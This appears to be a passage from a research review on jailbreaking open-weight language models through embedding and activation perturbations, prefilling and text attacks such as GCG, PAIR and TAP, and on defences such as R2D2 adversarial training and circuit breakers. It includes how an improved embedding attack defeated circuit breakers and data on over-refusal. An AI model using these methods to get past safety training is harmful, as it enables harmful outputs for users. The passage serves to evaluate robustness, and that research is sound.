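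The table probably overstates the contrast. Schwinn and colleagues describe the 20 evaluations only for their own attack, so the text attacks may have had fewer chances to succeed. Zou and colleagues had reported a 56% success rate for GCG on Llama 2, though they used different requests and judged success by searching for phrases. The times for the embedding attack also look too short for a full search of 200 steps. They may cover only the steps until the model first agrees to help, which took nine on average. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) reports an average of 1.19 minutes for a gradient-based embedding attack, which is still far quicker than GCG.

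The adaptive attack is more relevant to the question of transfer because it reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2 using only text. Llama 2 was therefore already vulnerable to text attacks, and the embedding attack only found a failure much faster and without a hand-written template.

### One perturbation for unseen requests

Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal perturbation on half of the standard HarmBench requests and appended it to each request in the other half. On Llama 2, it succeeded for 91.6% of these unseen requests. An attacker who has found such a perturbation doesn't need to search again for each new request.

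In this respect a universal perturbation resembles fine-tuning, the usual way to remove a model's refusals. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 conversations from a collection of attempts to elicit harmful answers. The fine-tuned model answered 88.8% of the same unseen requests. The universal perturbation matched that after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20, with less memory and without any examples of harmful answers. The difference in success is small, and the comparison uses one fine-tuning recipe that the researchers might have been able to improve.

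A longer search or more vectors did not always help. In the earlier version of the paper, universal perturbations from the end of the search did worse than those from earlier in it. On Vicuna, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew. Schwinn and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting. The search optimizes only for the agreeing opening, so a long search or one with many vectors can find vectors that produce the opening but spoil the rest of the response.

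### From vectors back to text

Users of a hosted chatbot can't send it vectors, so the attack matters little there unless it can be converted into text. The simplest way to do that is to replace each optimised vector with the nearest token, but Schwinn and colleagues found that this doesn't produce an effective text attack, just as it didn't in the four-token model.

A less direct method did work. Schwinn and colleagues applied a universal perturbation to Llama 2 and asked the altered model to write text attacks for requests that the perturbation had not been optimised on. The unaltered model generally declined to write any, but the altered model wrote 200 for each request, and these attacks reached an ASR of 43.6%. If a request counted as a success when any one of its 200 attacks worked, the average attack could have been very weak, because independent attacks that each worked 0.3% of the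 time would give about the same ASR. Even so, access to a model's weights can help someone attack it, or a similar model, through text alone.

### Can unbounded vectors force any answer?

One objection to the 100% rate is that an attacker who can choose the vectors freely can perhaps make a model output anything at all. A harmful answer would then be no evidence about the model's safety training.

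Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, provides the evidence for this worry. Fort took models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, added a perturbation to the vectors just after the embedding layer, and tried to make each model continue with a string of randomly chosen tokens. Random strings are a hard target because nothing in the model's training makes them likely. The longest string that an attacker could dictate half the time followed a simple rule,

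$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f a}{n},$$

where $a$ is the number of vectors under the attacker's control, $f$ is the fraction of coordinates they may change in each, and $n$ is the number of different prompts that one perturbation has to serve. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters it was about 128, so a single vector could dictate about 128 tokens. Replacing tokens in the prompt was much less powerful: in a model with 70 million parameters, the attacker needed about eight input tokens to control one output token, while one vector controlled 24.

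Fort explains $\kappa$ by counting bits. A vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each contains $dp$ bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the attacker has to spend $\chi$ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

$$\kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}.$$

Fort calls $\chi$ the attack resistance and measured values between 15 and 25 in one family of models. If Llama 2 7B had the same resistance, an attacker could control roughly 175 to 290 tokens by changing one vector, which has 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each. This estimate extrapolates to a larger model from a different family, but it exceeds the 100 tokens that Schwinn and colleagues generated for each answer.

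However, their attack targeted only the agreeing opening, not those 100 tokens. The model wrote the text that followed, so there was no harmful answer for the search to copy into the vectors. But Schwinn and colleagues supplied the opening themselves when they generated the answers. Anyone with the weights can do this without changing an embedding, so part of the success may be due to the opening. A run with the opening but without the vectors would show how much.

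Universal perturbations are better evidence of what a model already knows and can do. Under Fort's rule, a perturbation optimized for 100 prompts can control only a hundredth as much text for each, and it can't contain specific answers to requests left out of the search. The 91.6% on unseen requests must therefore come mostly from knowledge and abilities that Llama 2 already had. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used only universal attacks for this reason in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, citing Fort's result.

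Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. This model answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. A universal perturbation raised the figure to 30.9%, even though the attack's targets contained no answers. But the attack allowed repeated tries at each question, and drawing 100 random answers from the same model without any perturbation reached 27.8%. The experiment therefore shows that the model still contained the knowledge, but not that extracting it required an embedding attack.

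These replies address where the answers come from, but a score of 100% is still not useful for comparing defences, because an unbounded attack may reach it whether a model is defended well or badly. The effort the attack takes could be more informative. Fort suspected that adversarial training changes $\chi$, and if it does, an attack on a defended model might need more vectors or more steps, even though it eventually succeeds.

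### Results on newer models

Later tests found the attack less reliable. In the 2025 paper on toxicity attenuation, the embedding attack's success rate ranged from 41.92% to 89.23%. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) ran the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* on six open-weight models, including two from 2025, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. They drew 20 answers to each of 100 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if a language model judged any of its answers unsafe, and the researchers checked those unsafe answers by reading them.

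| Model | No attack | Improved GCG | Embedding attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |

Only the first four rows are informative, because the last two models answered almost everything without an attack. On those four, the embedding attack beat the text attack by 10 to 17 percentage points, a much smaller lead than in the original experiments. On Mistral, the embedding attack did worse than no attack, so the vectors must have damaged some answers the model would otherwise have given. Different ways of counting may explain part of the drop from 100%. Dubey and colleagues seem to have drawn their 20 answers from one finished attack, and they report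 that further answers rarely changed the outcome. Schwinn and colleagues took theirs from 20 different stages of the search, some of which worked better than the final one.

Dubey and colleagues' noise attack added random numbers to the embeddings of the whole request, with no gradient or target, and tried again until an unsafe answer appeared. The results in the noise column are surprising because random changes to embeddings should mostly cancel out, but the noise was large. It was more than twice as long as the embeddings on Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, and 39% as long on Phi-4-mini. The noise attack also had more chances, with up to 160 tries for some requests to Qwen 2.5, compared with 20 for the other attacks. Many of the answers it produced were nonsense, but it avoids the forced-output objection because the noise contains no information about what the answer should be.

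*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared an embedding attack with several kinds of fine-tuning on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family from 2025. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They tuned each attack separately for each model and discarded settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples reached an average of 0.82, while the embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This reverses the ranking in *Soft Prompt Threats*, probably because *TamperBench* involved a more thorough search for effective fine-tuning settings and scored the quality of answers as well as compliance.

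These are mostly small models, and the developers of larger ones have published little comparable evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests in which someone tampers with the model. The only model it names as having been tested against fine-tuning attacks before release is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

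### What Llama's safety training can tell us

The results on Llama 2 are evidence about adversarial training only to the extent that Meta used adversarial prompts to train it. If the safety data included attacks that people had written in advance, then training on fixed adversarial text did not stop an embedding attack. Even then, we would need a copy of the model trained without those prompts to know whether they made the attack any harder. Meta's own tests don't answer this question, since Che and colleagues note that its reported attempts to break Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release included no attacks on activations or weights.

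Llama 2 cannot have been trained on GCG suffixes, because the paper that introduced GCG attacked the finished model. Its failure against embedding attacks is therefore not direct evidence about a defence like R2D2, which exposes the model to new suffixes throughout training.

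## The first test of a model trained on adversarial text

Training a model against GCG seemed too slow to be practical when GCG first appeared. Image researchers can build a strong attack in fewer than ten gradient steps, but GCG could take hours on several processors to find a single string. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore skipped the search and trained on adversarial text fixed in advance. They fine-tuned Meta's first-generation LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions. One time in five, they substituted a harmful prompt from an Anthropic collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, and trained the model to refuse it.

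Adding the harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made almost no difference. A model fine-tuned without them fulfilled 95% of plain harmful requests and 96% of those with a GCG suffix. With them mixed in, it fulfilled 94% and 96%. When Jain and colleagues added the prompts in a second round of training instead, it fulfilled 89% and 95%.

We can learn little from this result about whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another, because the model had hardly any protection. It barely learned to refuse plain requests. Jain and colleagues also tried a harsher version of the training, which lowered the probability of the harmful answers in the collection. That model responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With a smaller share of harmful prompts, it repeated a single token in response to almost everything.

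### How R2D2 works

Mazeika and colleagues brought the search into training with R2D2, which they published with HarmBench in February 2024. They cut its cost by reusing attacks, an idea they took from faster versions of adversarial training. They keep a pool of 180 cases, each of which pairs an adversarial prompt with a target, the opening of a harmful answer. Each training step then has four parts:

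1. Draw eight cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it currently is, and keep the improved text in the pool.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on these eight cases, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.

After every 50 training steps, they reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

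The weights change only a little from one training step to the next, so a suffix that nearly worked a few steps ago is a good place to resume the search. R2D2 takes 40 search steps for eight cases, while running GCG from scratch would take 4,000 at the usual 500 each. But its search is less thorough, so it solves the inner part of the min-max problem only roughly. Over 500 training steps, each place in the pool comes up about 22 times on average and receives about 111 steps of GCG, and many suffixes get fewer because of the resets.

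The away and toward losses are the same as in refusal training, but computed on the whole adversarial prompt and with one fixed sentence as the refusal. The away loss changes the weights to make the target less likely, countering GCG, which changes the prompt to make it more likely. The loss is about 2.3 when the target has a probability of 0.9 and only 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.01, so once the harmful opening is improbable, training stops lowering its probability. A loss that kept lowering it could ruin the model, as the harsher version of Jain and colleagues' training did.

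The away and toward losses only train the model to begin its answer with a refusal instead of an agreement. Neither loss uses examples in which the model has to stop partway through a harmful answer.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of the open model Mistral 7B, which had no chat training. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. For the utility loss, they used UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had made from the same base. Zephyr was trained to be helpful but had no training against harmful requests.

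### Results on text attacks

R2D2 had a lower ASR than Zephyr under every attack in HarmBench, but the difference varied widely. The table shows some of the results, measured on 400 harmful requests.

| Attack | Source of the adversarial text | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | An older search of the same type | 60.5% | 5.5% |
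| Human jailbreaks | Templates that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Language model imitating earlier attempts | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | Language model rewriting the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Language model exploring a tree of rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Mazeika and colleagues noted that R2D2 helped least against the attacks that differ most from GCG, and suggested that developers may have to train on several kinds of attack. The three attacks that R2D2 resisted poorly all use a second language model to write fluent prompts, and its training included nothing like them. But human jailbreaks and AutoDAN prompts are also readable, and R2D2 resisted both fairly well, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

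GCG suffixes also made R2D2 less likely to comply than it was with no attack. The effect is clearest for the 100 requests that include a passage of context. R2D2 fulfilled 48% of these without a suffix but only 21% with one. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to refuse requests containing strings of nonsense, which could protect it very well against suffixes without making it much better at recognising harmful requests. Alternatively, the nonsense may have spoiled some of its answers.

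The ASR for GCG is low because its search failed. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against R2D2, it couldn't reach a low loss, although it could on Zephyr. R2D2's training may have made harmful openings improbable whatever the input, or it may only have made the suffixes that still work hard to find. An embedding attack can help distinguish between these explanations, because it minimises the same loss without being confined to tokens.

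Mazeika and colleagues gave a reason to expect the protection to carry over to embedding attacks. They argued that adversarial training on images makes a network's output change more smoothly around each picture, while training against jailbreaks restricts what the model can output. If R2D2 really removed harmful openings from the model's possible outputs, the protection should work whether an attacker changes the text or the embeddings. But every attack they ran on R2D2 produced text, so their results couldn't confirm this.

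### The same model under vector attacks

The direct test came four months later, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed a different defence, circuit breaking, and used R2D2 as a comparison. Zou, Phan and colleagues attacked R2D2 alongside Mistral 7B Instruct, Mistral's own chat model.

Two of the attacks by Zou and colleagues worked on vectors. The embedding attack followed the method of Schwinn and colleagues. For the activation attack, Zou and colleagues computed the difference in activations between the prompts in pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences at each layer. While the model ran, they added a multiple of that direction to its activations at ten layers. This method closely resembles work with the refusal direction, though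 the calculation differs slightly. They evaluated all attacks with the HarmBench judge and checked its verdicts by hand.

The tests also included prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. TAP-T, one of the text attacks, reuses prompts that TAP found by attacking GPT-4.

| Attack | Mistral Instruct | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
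| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 71% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Activation | 73.7% | 30.7% | 58% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 51% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 46.3% | 50% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 20% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 14% |

R2D2 gave only partial protection against the embedding attack, which still succeeded on nearly half of the requests, about six times as often as GCG. A low ASR under GCG was therefore a poor guide to what someone with the weights could do. Following the gradient was still enough to find vectors that produced harmful openings, so R2D2 hadn't made those openings improbable for every input.

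The last two rows are evidence against the idea that embeddings are a special weakness of training on text. R2D2 reduced the success of both vector attacks far more than that of PAIR or TAP-T, which use only text. The TAP-T prompts were written for another company's model, without access to R2D2, yet they succeeded more often than vectors optimised with full access to the weights. Other unfamiliar text attacks became much less successful, with rates falling from 77.4% to 14.2% for jailbreaks written by people and from 34.1% to 4.7% for requests translated into other languages.

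Prefilling, which means typing in an agreeable opening sentence for the model's reply, had almost the same success rate as the embedding attack on R2D2 and a slightly higher one on Mistral Instruct. An attacker with the weights therefore gained nothing by optimising vectors. Schwinn and colleagues had supplied such openings in their own attack, so it was unclear how much the vectors contributed. These figures suggest that the opening alone can account for a lot of the attack's success.

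The matching totals also fit the way R2D2 works. Its two safety losses only train the model to begin with a refusal, and both attacks get past that beginning. If this explanation is right, the weakness comes from what the model is trained to do and has little to do with the difference between tokens and vectors. The explanation is incomplete, however, because R2D2 also halved the success of prefilling, so some tendency to refuse must have survived beyond the first sentence. The two attacks may also succeed on different requests despite having the same total.

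### How much of the reduction comes from adversarial training?

The two models differ in more than adversarial training. They share a base, but Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Instruct with its own data and methods, while Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned R2D2 on UltraChat. Without any attack, Mistral Instruct fulfilled 57.8% of harmful requests and R2D2 fulfilled 16.5%. Zou and colleagues call Mistral Instruct "refusal trained", but Mazeika and colleagues list it as a model whose developers took no specific safety measures. Some of the drop under every attack may therefore come from ordinary refusal training, which R2D2 includes and Mistral Instruct largely lacks.

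A rough correction is to count only what each attack added. If a model fulfils a share $a_0$ of requests without an attack and $a$ with one, the attack's net gain, as a share of the requests that the model had turned down, is

$$g=\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

The embedding attack's net gain, $g$, is 81% on Mistral Instruct and 36% on R2D2. For the activation attack, it is 38% and 17%. R2D2 still cuts both by more than half, so its protection against vector attacks doesn't come only from refusing more plain requests. R2D2 looks worse against the text attacks on this measure. TAP-T's net gain is 66% on Mistral Instruct and 63% on R2D2, and PAIR's rises from 28% to 52%. The correction is crude, partly because an attack can also spoil answers the model would otherwise have given, and partly because R2D2 turns down many easy requests that Mistral Instruct fulfils without an attack.

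We can also compare R2D2 with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which refused plain requests about as often, fulfilling 12.4% of them. Zou and colleagues ran the same attacks on both models.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 16.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 7.8% |
| Embedding | 80.4% | 46.3% |
| Activation | 91.2% | 30.7% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 46.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 59.9% |
| TAP-T | 17.4% | 68.7% |

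Llama 3 readily refused plain requests, but this gave it very little protection against vector attacks. R2D2 resisted those attacks much better than Llama 3, though it was much more vulnerable to rewritten requests. This again suggests that training on suffixes found by search adds some protection against vector attacks beyond what ordinary refusal provides. But the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two models have different base models and training histories, and Zou and colleagues used a larger multiple of the direction when they attacked Llama 3's activations.

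An experiment could separate the effects of refusal training and adversarial training by training two copies of one base model on the same conversations and harmful requests, with GCG suffixes added for only one copy. It would then run the same vector attacks on both. Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training on plain requests did nothing to stop PAIR, so there is no reason to assume that the copy trained without suffixes would do well. Without that experiment, the reductions of 50% and 58% are best read as the combined effect of both kinds of training.

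The 46.3% figure probably also underestimates what an embedding attack can achieve, because the same attack reached only 9.6% to 15.7% on models with circuit breakers, while Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on every request against such models.

Few studies have tested embedding attacks on a model trained on adversarial text. Mazeika and colleagues ran none on R2D2, and most later comparisons with it use text attacks. The evidence on whether training against adversarial text found by search protects embeddings therefore comes largely from a single column of results for one 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024.

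Attacks on the embeddings are informative, though some researchers doubt that they matter much. They measure how general a model's protection is, which even a developer who only serves the model through an API has reason to care about. R2D2's failures against PAIR and TAP-T show that a model can look almost immune to one text attack while remaining open to others. Zou and colleagues object that access to the embeddings is an unrealistically strong assumption about the attacker. Jain and colleagues had earlier made a related point, that anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, without a clever attack. That is a good reason not to rely on R2D2 to keep an open-weight model safe.

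### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can lower its ASR under any attack by refusing more requests of every kind, so R2D2's figures mean little without its refusal rate on harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured this rate on 500 non-toxic requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. Mistral Instruct refused 2.0% of them and R2D2 10.6%.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused harmless requests far more often when they were phrased as commands. Most of HarmBench's harmful requests are commands, such as "Give instructions" or "Write". The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style, asking for things like a short story or an explanation of photosynthesis. Zephyr answered all 40, while R2D2 answered 17. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a harmful request phrased as a command but answered it when it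 was phrased as a polite question.

R2D2 had evidently learned, at least somewhat, to associate commands with refusal. This is understandable, since the harmful requests in its training were also phrased as commands. The utility loss should have countered this association, because UltraChat is full of harmless instructions, but didn't eliminate it.

Xhonneux and colleagues reworded HarmBench requests as polite questions to test how often politeness alone would get a model to comply. R2D2 fulfilled 12.5% of them, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr. The wording of a request therefore matters, but R2D2 still refuses most of the polite versions. Its true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers noticed that the judge had labeled several harmful answers safe.

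R2D2's sensitivity to wording may be another reason it did better against vectors than against PAIR and TAP-T. Those two attacks rewrite the request, which can remove whatever the model has learned to react to. The embedding attack leaves the request unchanged and adds vectors after it. These can't change what the model computes while processing the request itself, so if phrasing the request as a command is a cue for refusal, that cue remains. Running the embedding attack on politely worded requests would test this idea. An ASR much higher than 46.3% would mean that part of the apparent protection in vector space is a reaction to style.

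Over-refusal is easy to miss in standard tests. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, is normally run without the chat template, and in that setting R2D2 scored 61.7%, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the questions into the template, as any chat program would, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 and the original Zephyr refused none. Safety tests generally use the template, so a developer who runs both kinds of test in the usual way measures safety with the template and usefulness without it.

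Estimates differ on how much the training reduced the model's general quality. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, R2D2 got 6.0 in both HarmBench and the later comparison by Zou and colleagues. But HarmBench reports 6.5 for Mistral Instruct, and Zou and colleagues report 7.6. The loss was either a modest 0.5 points or a considerable 1.6, depending on which baseline score is right.

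Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a text attack that R2D2 had not been trained against, which puts 64 examples of answered requests before the harmful one. Across 40 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on Zephyr and 42.5% on R2D2. This 56% relative reduction is close to those Zou and colleagues found for vector attacks, but here the comparison model, Zephyr, shared R2D2's base model and was trained on much the same conversations.

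### What happens during training

The published R2D2 model is only the end point of its training. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeated the training on Mistral 7B and examined the model during training. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. As a control, they trained a second copy for the same number of steps on ordinary conversations only.

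They measured robustness in two ways. For the fixed attack, they generated GCG suffixes once and used the same ones on every version of the model. For the renewed attacks, they ran GCG or AutoDAN again on each version they tested. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look superficially like unsafe ones.

| Measure | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
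| Fixed GCG, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Fixed GCG, control | 50.5% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| Renewed GCG, R2D2 | 0% | – | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Renewed AutoDAN, R2D2 | 0% | – | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, R2D2 | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Safe prompts refused, control | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The perfect scores at steps 50 and 100 are not evidence of useful protection, because the model also refused every safe prompt. On a separate set of 60 harmless tasks, three people rated none of its answers at step 50 as even partly helpful. The model became more helpful with further training. By step 500, they rated 25% of its answers as fully helpful, about the same as for the control, and another 62% as partly helpful. But the model also became easier to attack over the same period.

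The fixed attack badly understated the model's vulnerability. At step 250 it succeeded on 3.5% of requests, while a renewed attack, in which Lan and colleagues ran GCG against that version of the model, succeeded on 41.5%. At step 500 the renewed attack reached 61.3%, slightly more than the fixed attack achieved on the control. Lan and colleagues did not run a renewed attack on the control, which would presumably have done worse against one, so R2D2 may still have been more robust.

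These results are hard to reconcile with HarmBench, where GCG optimised directly against R2D2 had a success rate of only 5.5%. Both studies used the same main settings for the search during training: 180 cases, eight updates per step and five GCG steps per update. But Lan and colleagues used LoRA, which limits how much training can change the model. Training length may also differ. HarmBench describes 500 steps, but Xhonneux and colleagues, who worked from its released code, count 2,000 steps with 32 harmful cases in each. If they are right, Lan and colleagues' model had much less adversarial training than the published one. Lan and colleagues also did only one run. It shows that a model trained this way can readily go from refusing everything to failing under renewed attack, but it doesn't show that the published R2D2 model is as weak as theirs.

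Lan and colleagues ran no embedding attacks, but they did intervene on activations to find out how the model controls its refusals. They found candidate directions the way Arditi and colleagues did, then chose the one that best controlled refusal among those whose removal had little effect on the model's likely responses to safe prompts. The best direction lay in layer 23 or 24 during the first 100 steps and had moved to the first layer by step 250.

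In one version of the test they removed only this direction. In another, they removed three directions from the same layer at once. If the columns of $U$ are the three directions, at right angles and scaled to length one, an activation $h$ becomes

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h.$$

Removing the refusal direction made the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied answer harmful requests, but late in this model's training it had the opposite effect. At step 500, removing three directions lowered the ASR of the fixed attack from 25% to zero and raised the share of safe prompts refused from 22.8% to 96.8%. Only 3.3% of answers to the harmless tasks were still fully helpful. Removing the single direction lowered the ASR almost as much, to 0.3%, but raised the share of safe prompts refused only to 36.4%.

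This result does not show that R2D2 makes a model immune to this sort of tampering. Lan and colleagues removed directions at one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed theirs at every layer. The directions found late in training also had a much weaker connection with refusal. Lan and colleagues added the chosen direction to safe prompts and scored how closely the activations came to resemble those of harmful prompts. The score fell from about 0.97 early in training to 0.20 at the end. Removing a late direction may have left refusal intact but damaged something the model needs to recognise a harmless request. On the published R2D2 model, the activation attack by Zou and colleagues raised the success rate of harmful requests from 16.5% to 30.7%.

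## Stronger tests and what they predict

R2D2's score of 46.3% under an embedding attack comes from a paper mainly about a different defence, circuit breaking. Zou and colleagues designed it to work without adversarial training, and their embedding attack rarely succeeded against it. A month later, two other researchers broke it completely with a better version of the same attack. Their result changes how we should read R2D2's score and raises the question of what we can learn from a test on vectors if a good enough attack defeats every model.

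### Circuit breakers

R2D2's safety losses work only on the model's output. Zou and colleagues argue that such a model can still produce harmful answers for anyone who gets past its refusal. Circuit breaking instead changes the model's activations while it produces harmful text. Zou and colleagues expect these activations to be much the same whatever provokes the text. If so, a developer needs examples of harmful answers but no examples of attacks.

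Training starts from a finished chat model and uses two sets of text. The first, $x_s$, contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The second, $x_r$, contains text on which the model should stay as it is, such as ordinary conversations. Write $h_0$ for the activations of the original model and $h_\theta$ for those of the copy in training. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h_0(x_s)\cdot h_\theta(x_s)}{\lVert h_0(x_s)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_\theta(x_s)\rVert_2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2.$$

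The fraction in the first loss is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations behind harmful text away from their original direction, so that later layers can't use them as before, and the model tends to produce nonsense. The second loss keeps the activations on all other text where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

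$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training begins with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both losses.

Models that already refuse well, such as Llama 3, are harder to train this way because a harmful request may produce the activations of refusal instead of those behind a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the request and keeping only the answer. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 processor, compared with 16 hours on eight for R2D2.

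With circuit breakers, the embedding attack's success rate fell from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Conversation scores hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

Circuit breakers also resisted prefilling, which succeeded on 46.9% of requests to R2D2 but only 4.9% for Mistral with circuit breakers and 3.3% for Llama 3 with them. This fits the two designs, since R2D2 is trained only on how to begin an answer, while circuit breaking also acts on the rest of it. When Zou and colleagues gave the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer, its activations diverged from those of the original model from layer 10 onward, before it had generated any text.

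### A better embedding attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these scores suspiciously good. In earlier work on other kinds of models, attacks that could change an input without limit should always have succeeded, so a low success rate suggested that the attack had searched poorly. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack, without tuning any of them.

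The original attack took ordinary gradient steps, and its success depended heavily on the step size. Schwinn and Geisler replaced these with the signed steps described earlier, which stay the same length however small the gradient is. The original search also started from a row of identical, meaningless tokens, and the attacked models would often agree to help and then repeat that token over and over. Schwinn and Geisler prevented this by starting from ordinary written instructions. Finally, they judged 20 outputs per request, as Schwinn and colleagues had done.

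| Embedding attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 outputs judged | 100% | 100% |

The new optimiser and starting point made the attack about four to five times as successful with no extra computation. Schwinn and Geisler report them together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Judging by the repeated tokens, some of the original failures were probably faults in the attack. The models had begun to comply, but the leftover starting tokens then spoiled the answer.

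Judging 20 outputs gives the judge more chances to be wrong, so Schwinn and Geisler read some of the answers themselves. In a random sample of 20 answers, the judge had wrongly labeled one as harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers the judge had labeled harmless, three were harmful. The judge's mistakes therefore probably don't explain the 100%.

The same attack also succeeded on every request to three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler did not try it on R2D2. The 46.3% success rate against R2D2 came from the original attack, which had a weaker optimiser and starting point. We should therefore treat 46.3% as a lower bound, because a better search could only find more successes, and 20 outputs per request would add others.

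It is harder to predict how far R2D2's score would rise. The original attack worked on most requests to the ordinary chat models, so it may have been particularly weak against circuit breakers, and we can't simply multiply R2D2's score by four or five. But Mistral Instruct, the comparison model, was already at 92.1% and could rise only slightly. Any large increase for R2D2 would therefore shrink the 50% reduction that adversarial training seemed to bring, and the reduction would disappear if both models reached 100%. The apparent advantage of circuit breakers over R2D2 under this attack is just as uncertain.

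### Ranking models that all fail

Models that all fail under an unbounded attack can still differ in robustness. In the four-token example, the attacker has to move an embedding by 0.19 to defeat the score $s(e)$ but by 1.5 to defeat $t(e)$. Training that turned $s(e)$ into $t(e)$ would improve robustness, although the unbounded attack's success rate would be 100% before and after.

A better comparison measures how much the attacker has to do. For each request $i$, let $\epsilon_i$ be the radius of the smallest perturbation that produces a harmful answer. The success rate as a function of the radius is then

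$$\mathrm{ASR}(\epsilon)=\frac1N\,\#\{\,i:\epsilon_i\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where $\#$ counts the requests that meet the condition. The curve starts at the success rate of plain requests and rises as the attacker gains room. If one model's curve lies below another's at every radius, it is more robust to this kind of attack. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how large a change we care about. Embeddings are longer in some models than in others, so the radius should be a share of the average embedding length, as it is in the training by Xhonneux and colleagues. For appended vectors, it can limit the distance from the tokens where the search starts.

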